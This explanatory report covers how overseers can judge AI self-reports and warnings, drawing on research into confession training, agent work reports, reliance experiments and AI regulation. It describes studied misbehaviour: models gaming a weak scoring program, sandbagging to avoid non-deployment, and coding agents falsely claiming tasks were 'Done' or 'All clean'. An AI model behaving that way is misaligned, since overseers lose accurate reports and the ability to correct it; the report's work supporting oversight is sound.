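OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. By this description, the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. An overseer needs to know the share of violations that go unreported, so a buyer should ask for that figure.

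OpenAI also trained a model using a weak program to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to trick the program with its answers, as in the letter. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until it admitted nearly all its failures to comply.

### Mistakes the model doesn't detect

Almost all the missing confessions came from what OpenAI calls genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but less reassuring for a doctor, because a model that has learned the wrong dose will probably list "give the correct starting dose" in its confession as an instruction it followed. Confessions should therefore help more with shortcuts and broken rules than with honest errors, which were the only kind the software in the earlier sections made.

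Barak and colleagues found other gaps in their January 2026 follow-up. After training, the model was generally more likely to link its bad behavior to an instruction it had broken. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the incomplete confessions were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. An overseer who read such a confession might mistake the wrong answers for a lack of ability.

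A confession also follows a fixed form and may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, so Barak and colleagues see it as a complement to the model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while it works on an answer. They gave an AI monitor the chain of thought, the confession, or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions sometimes improved its results. Many of these tests measured whether a hint influenced an answer, which is not the kind of wrongdoing a confession is meant to report.

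The chain of thought may not always be readable. Confessions worked even when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, so they might remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to follow. But an overseer who had only the confession could check it only against the answer.

### Honesty that changes from one training run to the next

A vendor that doesn't reward honest reports may still get them, but perhaps not reliably. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small language model 20 times to combine four numbers to reach a target, rewarding only right answers. The model already tended to admit failure before this training. Afterward, the 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

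The versions differed only in random details of their training. In the most extreme of eight further tests, the researchers saved a model halfway through training and continued training it from there ten separate times. The share of failures that the resulting models reported ranged from 11% to 88%.

The researchers more than halved the spread by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior on problems it failed. This reduced accuracy somewhat in the small models. Two other model families varied much less, and the experiments used puzzles and fairly small models. Still, a vendor's update could leave accuracy unchanged and halve the share of failures the model reports. The hospital should retest self-reports after every update, as it does its failure warnings.

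### When an agent reports that it has finished

An overseer can read a single answer in full, but may see only the final report of an agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents did. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

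The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done real work too. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but had sent its changes to the wrong place. Another reported "All clean" after cutting a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been examined, which could have appeared even if the checker had found errors.

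Agents seem to overstate their success more often than they knowingly pass off a shortcut as finished work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Most setups never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. Each setup had only 12 chances to do so, too few to rule out a rate of one in ten.

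Reports of failure are more trustworthy than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked agents to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. With so few reports, the true error rate for this second group could still be around 15%, but an overseer with limited time should check the reports of success first.

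How often agents wrongly claim success depends heavily on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures in some customer-service settings, but in only 3% of failures in a telecom setting where the customer also had to act. The telecom customer may have noticed that the problem was not solved.

Having a second AI read the report is unreliable. None of the AI judges Advani tested on the customer-service tasks had an AUC above 0.65, and a confident closing message tended to sway them. Checking each claim against the records seems to work better. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model caught 60% when they simply asked whether it could find any. About one in eleven of the detector's alarms was false, so someone still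 has to look at the evidence.

### What an end-of-task report should contain

Suppose the hospital asks a coding agent to make its image viewer show the portable-scanner warning on scans from two machines, A and B. The agent reports, "Done. The warning now appears on all portable scans." A more useful report would include the following.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent checked, and how | "The warning appeared on three saved scans from machine A." |
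| Steps not verified | "I had no scans from machine B and did not test the live viewer." |
| Assumptions | "I assumed both machines write PORTABLE in the image file." |
| Instructions departed from | "You asked me to leave the shared settings alone. I changed one line." |
| Untrusted material used | "I took the machine codes from a public web forum." |

Each line gives the overseer something to check. She can open a scan from machine B, look at the changed setting, or compare the codes with the manufacturer's manual. She needs to know about the forum post because its author may have been mistaken, or may have planted instructions for agents to follow. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting each claim of success with the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unchecked, as the first two lines do. They note that nobody has yet tested whether such reports improve people's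 decisions.

The agent shouldn't write all of this itself. Only it can supply its assumptions, but the software that runs it can record every command, changed file and opened page, which is safer for the same reason as with citations. Simple rules can then catch some false reports without a second AI. *Low-Cost Assays* checks for agents that claim the tests passed without running any, delete something without mentioning it, or change files and report almost nothing.

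### Testing the agent instead of asking it

An overseer can also set the agent's account aside and measure how dependable it is. Rabanser and colleagues propose running each task several times, rewording the instructions, making tools fail on purpose, and rating the harm when an agent breaks a rule. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

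This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. It is 0.36 if the agent succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. A consistent failure scores well because people can plan around it by giving that task to someone else.

Consistency was low in all 15 models. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

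The hospital could have the agent do the warning job five times on a copy of the viewer. If only three attempts work, an engineer should inspect the code regardless of the agent's report. But the reruns alone won't reveal a wrong assumption about machine B that all five attempts share. Some tasks also can't be repeated on a live system, since running a refund task five times could issue five refunds.

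### Small faults in place of serious ones

Suppose people approve 70% of an agent's reports that list no faults, 80% of those that list a minor fault, and 30% of those that list a serious one. The minor fault raises approval because it makes the agent seem candid. These figures are invented, but students in Dzindolet's study also trusted an aid more after learning why it might err. If a job has both a minor fault and a serious one, the report most likely to win approval mentions only the minor one. Training that rewards approval will then make such reports more common, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

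Penalizing false claims doesn't solve this, because an agent can avoid making them by claiming less. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the report separately from the work. An evaluator would compare three reports on the same piece of work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

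Confession training removes one incentive to hide a serious fault, since admitting it can't lower the reward for the answer. But the scoring program still has to detect when a confession leaves a fault out. Barak and colleagues argue that confessions work partly because it is easier to verify one admitted fault than to find every fault in an answer. By the same reasoning, a program that can confirm a minor fault the model admits may well miss a serious one it leaves out. The confession results don't show that models exploit this. The tests measured whether a model admitted a particular kind of bad behavior, not whether it listed its worst fault.

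A simple count of reported faults would hide the problem, because an agent that reports nine trivial faults and omits one serious one has reported 90% of them. Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1. With those weights, the same report would still score 2.25 out of 3.25, or 69%. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The hospital should likewise fail any report that omits a serious fault.

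The hospital can measure how often that happens by giving the agent jobs with a serious problem deliberately built in. For example, it could withhold all scans from machine B and check whether the report mentions that the warning is untested on that machine. If the agent leaves this out in 4 of 20 such jobs, the overseer should not treat a report that mentions no problem with machine B as evidence that the warning works there.

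## Testing whether the information improves decisions

Most of the calculations so far assume that a radiologist responds to a message in a particular way. The experiments show that this response is hard to predict, so a hospital should test a new display on its own staff before relying on it. The test should measure whether the display improves their judgment or only changes how often they agree with the software.

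### Two displays with the same score

Suppose the software gives yes-or-no answers on 100 scans, and 80 of the answers are right. Radiologists who use display A accept 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Those who use display B accept 68 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer results in a correct decision, so A leads to 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions and B leads to 68 + 14 = 82.

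| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | 76/80 = 95% | 68/80 = 85% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 14/20 = 70% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Team accuracy: share of final decisions that are right | 82% | 82% |
| Gain over the better of person and system alone | 2 points | 2 points |

The last row assumes that these radiologists would be right on 75% of the scans if they worked alone. The software's 80% is higher, so radiologists using the software must be right on more than 80% to do better than either would alone.

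Now suppose an update makes the software right 95% of the time, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. If *s* is the software's accuracy, *a* the acceptance rate for right answers and *b* the rate for wrong ones, then

team accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)

For display A this is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 92%. For display B it is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 84%. A is better when the software is right on more than 80% of scans, and B is better below that. If the software were right on only 70% of scans, the result would be about 76% for A and 81% for B.

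Neither display is good enough for the updated software, because a radiologist who accepted every answer it gave would be right 95% of the time. A vendor could still advertise a 17-point gain for display A by comparing it only with unaided radiologists.

The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose all the software's errors are missed collapsed lungs, and every right answer that people reject is "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). Accepting a wrong answer then leaves a collapsed lung untreated, while rejecting a right one leads only to an unnecessary test. In the table, the first mistake is assumed to be five times as harmful as the second.

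| Per 100 scans | A, software 80% right | B, software 80% right | A, software 95% right | B, software 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 12 | 4.75 | 14.25 |
| Total cost | 74 | 42 | 22.25 | 21.75 |

With the less accurate software, B costs much less than A, even though team accuracy is the same. With the more accurate software, A and B cost about the same, even though A leads to more correct decisions.

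An experimenter who measured only overreliance would prefer B in every case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 published experiments and found that 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance.

The formula can't replace a test at the real error rate, because acceptance rates may change when errors become rarer. Someone who sees a wrong answer in one of every 20 scans will probably check less carefully than someone who sees one in every five.

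### What acceptance rates leave out

A radiologist who accepts the software's correct answer may have reached it without help. Researchers therefore often ask people for their own answer before showing them the system's. They then calculate two rates from the cases where the person and the system disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the system's answer when it is right and they are wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the system is wrong.

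Suppose the radiologists who use display A first read the scans themselves. They are right on 64 of the 80 scans where the software is right, and on 11 of the 20 where it is wrong. They already had 64 of the 76 right answers they accept, so they switch to the right answer on 12 of the 16 scans where only the software was right. Their relative AI reliance is therefore 75%. They keep their own answer on 6 of the 11 scans where only they were right, so their relative self-reliance is 55%.

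Neither rate covers the nine scans that both the software and the radiologist got wrong at first. A failure warning could be especially useful on those scans, since it might prompt a second look when nothing else would. A test of warnings should therefore count those scans too.

Asking the radiologist for an answer first also changes the task, because she forms her own view before the software can influence it. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way. If the hospital's software will show its answer immediately, the test should too, and a separate group should read the scans without the software.

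In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to judging clinical software by whether people accept its advice. A clinician may follow only part of a recommendation, and a wrong diagnosis from the software may still prompt her to order a test that helps the patient. Software that does well in an experiment may also be useless on the ward if its advice appears after she has entered her order. They suggest making experimental tasks more like real work, for instance by having radiologists write their diagnosis as free text instead of accepting or rejecting a suggested one.

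The position paper reports no new experiment, but the two displays show how much the objection can matter. Suppose radiologists order a CT whenever they would have rejected the software's answer, and the CT is right 95% of the time.

| Per 100 scans | A, software 80% right | B, software 80% right | A, software 95% right | B, software 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTs ordered | 10 | 26 | 6 | 18 |
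| Correct decisions | 86 | 93 | 96 | 98 |

B now leads to more correct decisions than A even with the better software, and both displays beat the software alone. The extra CTs may not be worthwhile, since with the better software B requires about eight of them for each additional correct decision. But A would have scored more than seven points higher than B in a test that offered only "accept" and "reject".

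Sivaraman and colleagues still see a role for measures of reliance, and the hospital has good reason to keep them. If team accuracy falls, the acceptance rates can show whether people followed more bad advice or rejected more good advice, two problems that need different remedies.

Asking people which display they trust is a poor way to test whether it improves their decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a given level. A simulated AI gave them an answer with one of two kinds of explanation. People caught more of the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar meals, but they preferred and put more trust in explanations that listed the ingredients.

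In a second experiment, people predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the meal. This time they preferred and trusted the explanations that showed similar meals. Quizzing people on how the software behaves may therefore lead to a different display from the one they would prefer, or do best with, at work.

### Good, mediocre and poor predictions

A display that helps people when the software is right can do serious harm when the software is wrong, and averaging results across both situations can hide that harm. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment at Ohio State University that measured the two effects separately. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and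 low concern for other patients.

For every case, the participants saw a chart of the patient's vital signs and lab results. The chart came alone, with an AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. The researchers included cases where the AI did well, moderately well and badly.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the percentage was most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when it was most misleading. A drop of more than 100% suggests that they were more concerned about non-emergencies than emergencies, which fits the researchers' report that they mistook one for the other. Adding notes to the percentage made no significant difference. Notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

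The AI struggled with some cases that people handled easily, so the two could have corrected each other's mistakes. But when participants saw a misleading percentage, they did badly on those cases too. A hospital can't assume its staff will catch the software's errors just because they would get the same cases right on their own.

Suppose a test included nine cases with accurate predictions and one with a very misleading prediction. If we take the middle of each range and assume that unaided performance is equal on every case, the average would be (9 × 60 − 108) / 10, a gain of about 43%. A buyer who saw only that average would not know that the patient in the tenth case was in danger.

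Most of the participants were students, and they rated their concern rather than deciding on treatment. The experiment included no warnings about how the AI fails, so it doesn't show whether such warnings would have helped. The first design principle on the research team's preliminary list is that a machine should convey how it is out of step with the world, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The nursing results are a good reason to try this, but they aren't evidence that any particular message would achieve it.

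Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, and looking separately at cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails. They report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. The hospital should therefore include its senior radiologists in the test rather than assume they will recover. The researchers admit that this kind of testing is slower and more expensive than testing the software alone.

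### A test the hospital could run

The hospital could test a failure warning for its X-ray software like this:

1. **Use realistic overseers and workload.** Recruit radiologists who will use the software, and give them the usual screen, time pressure and queue. In the review of 22 experiments, 20 used laypeople.
2. **Choose scans by how the software did on them.** Include right answers, wrong answers with low confidence, wrong answers with high confidence, and scans unlike those in the software's original tests. Some of the errors should be ones that no warning covers.
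3. **Assign each radiologist at random to one display.** The four displays show the software's answer alone, with a confidence score, with failure information, or with both. A fifth group reads the scans without the software.
4. **Record what people do.** Note whether they accept, override or investigate, whether the final decision is right, how long it takes, and whether they open an earlier scan or other evidence. Questions about trust can come afterward.
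5. **Report each kind of case separately.** This includes the scans without warnings, where people may have started to rely on the software more.
6. **Repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary use.** This time, wrong answers should be about as common as they are on the ward.

Each radiologist should use only one of the displays. Someone who has learned from one display that the software does badly on portable scans will remember it when she moves to the display with only a confidence score, and that will make the second display look better than it is.

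Comparing the four displays shows whether a hospital needs both kinds of information. Suppose team accuracy is 82% with the answer alone, 85% with a confidence score, 87% with failure information and 88% with both. Failure information adds five points without the confidence score but only three with it, so the two are partly redundant. A hospital that already displays a good confidence score should expect the smaller gain.

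The test requires many decisions when errors are rare. Estimating to within about ten percentage points how often people accept wrong answers takes roughly 96 decisions on wrong answers. If the software errs on 5% of scans, the radiologists would have to make 1,920 decisions with each display. The hospital can save time by including more errors in the first round, using the formula to adjust for the real error rate, and then checking the most promising display at the normal rate.

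Those figures are based on the assumption that every decision is independent, which is too optimistic when one radiologist makes a hundred of them. A hospital with 12 radiologists would have only two or three per group, and differences in their skill could easily outweigh any difference between displays. The hospital would do better to compare just two displays or share the test with other hospitals.

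The repeat in step 6 matters because the first session can understate or overstate how much a warning helps. People may get better at using the warning, as they did in the hotel-review experiment, or they may stop reading it. Researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, according to the review of 22 experiments. A hospital can keep measuring reliance by mixing past scans with known answers into the normal queue, provided it removes them before they reach a current patient's record.

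### Separating the message from its format

If the test finds that a failure warning works better than a confidence score, the hospital still won't know whether the information or the presentation made the difference, because the warning is a sentence and the score is a number. The nursing study has the same problem. The AI's percentage appeared in a solid red bar, which, according to Rayo, overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had. The percentage may have had more influence because people found it more useful than the notes, or because the bar was red.

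Few experiments separate the effect of the information's content from the effect of its presentation, probably because each kind of information has a usual format. Designers show confidence as a percentage, a failure mode as a sentence and a source as a link. Comparing finished designs therefore changes the wording, length, color and position along with the content.

A better experiment would present each kind of information in both formats. For scans where the confidence score and the scanner's record both indicate 70% accuracy, the four messages could read:

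| Content | Short label | Sentence with a next step |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "This score: right 70%" | "The software is right on about 70% of scans with this score. Read this one yourself." |
| Failure mode | "Portable scanner: right 70%" | "The software is right on about 70% of scans from the portable scanner. Read this one yourself." |

All four would appear on the same scans, in the same place and color. A fifth group would see a neutral line such as "Scan received at 03:40," in case any extra text makes people slow down and look harder.

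Suppose accuracy is 84% with the confidence label, 88% with the confidence sentence, 85% with the failure label and 89% with the failure sentence. Switching from a label to a sentence adds four percentage points, while switching from confidence information to failure information that names the scanner adds one. A researcher who compared only the confidence label with the failure sentence would find a five-point gain and might credit all of it to the failure information.

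The sentences are longer than the labels and tell the radiologist what to do. To find out which difference matters, the researchers would need to test a version of the sentences without "Read this one yourself."

They would also need a second set of scans on which the two kinds of information disagree, such as portable scans with a confidence score of 99%. Behzad and colleagues left such cases out of their comparison.

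The size of such an experiment is another obstacle. Reliably detecting a five-point difference in accuracy when accuracy is around 82% takes about 930 independent decisions per group, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 25 times as many. A single hospital could probably measure the effect of a large change in format, but researchers would have to combine data from many hospitals to measure the effect of naming the scanner.

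### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to disclose much of the information that earlier sections recommend. The European Commission's *Article 13* reproduces the text in force in July 2026. Under that text, the instructions for use must state the system's limitations, its expected accuracy, and known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. When appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs on particular groups and what input data it needs.

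This information goes to the deployer, the organization that uses the system, and can be provided in a digital manual. The hospital's vendor could disclose the problem with portable scanners in that manual without putting a warning on any scan. In the traffic-light experiment, people who read a summary of an AI's weaknesses before starting did no better than people working alone.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate," to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and decide not to use it or to override it.

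In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it awkwardly places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's organization, where staffing and working conditions can contribute to it. Requiring awareness may also not be enough. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about commission and omission errors reduced only commission errors.

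None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

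The hospital's X-ray software would probably fall in the second row. If the vendor has put that model on the market by the deadline, it can keep selling the model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to regulated products whose own laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where, so the vendor's exact duties are unsettled.

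The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images can't qualify, so the hospital's X-ray program is a device. A program that suggests drug doses from a patient's record might be exempt. The exemption doesn't require professionals to actually review the basis, and in the experiment with links, most participants never opened one.

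A separate 2024 federal rule required makers of certified health records software to let users see information about the predictive tools they supply, including known limitations and uses to avoid. In December 2025 the government proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital should check whether its vendor still has to provide this information.

### Whether anyone has to prove that disclosure works

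None of these rules explicitly requires a company to show that its disclosures change overseers' decisions. The European Commission's *Article 9* comes closest. It requires testing against metrics set in advance to ensure that a high-risk system meets the requirements in the same section of the Act. That section includes Articles 13 and 14, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A regulator could reasonably read these provisions as requiring tests with people.

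The text doesn't say which metric to use or require a comparison with and without the information. A provider might argue that it only needs to show that users understand the manual and can find the override button. Morey and colleagues criticize Article 14 for not addressing how AI shapes people's decisions.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2020 rule for medical image analyzers, software that marks suspicious findings for a clinician, requires evidence that the device improves clinicians' performance in reading images. It also requires the labeling to describe situations in which the device may fail. But the evidence covers the product as a whole, so a manufacturer doesn't have to show that the description of failures contributed to the improvement.

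Enforcing a duty to prevent automation bias would be difficult even if the law were clearer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving the bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. A later CT scan can show whether a patient had a collapsed lung, but an asylum decision may have no correct answer to check it against. A regulator could still randomly assign officials to different displays and compare how often each group follows deliberately wrong recommendations.

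Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias. There is still time to do this, because only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared when the European Parliament updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), in October 2026. A standard on human oversight could require providers to report how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without each warning.
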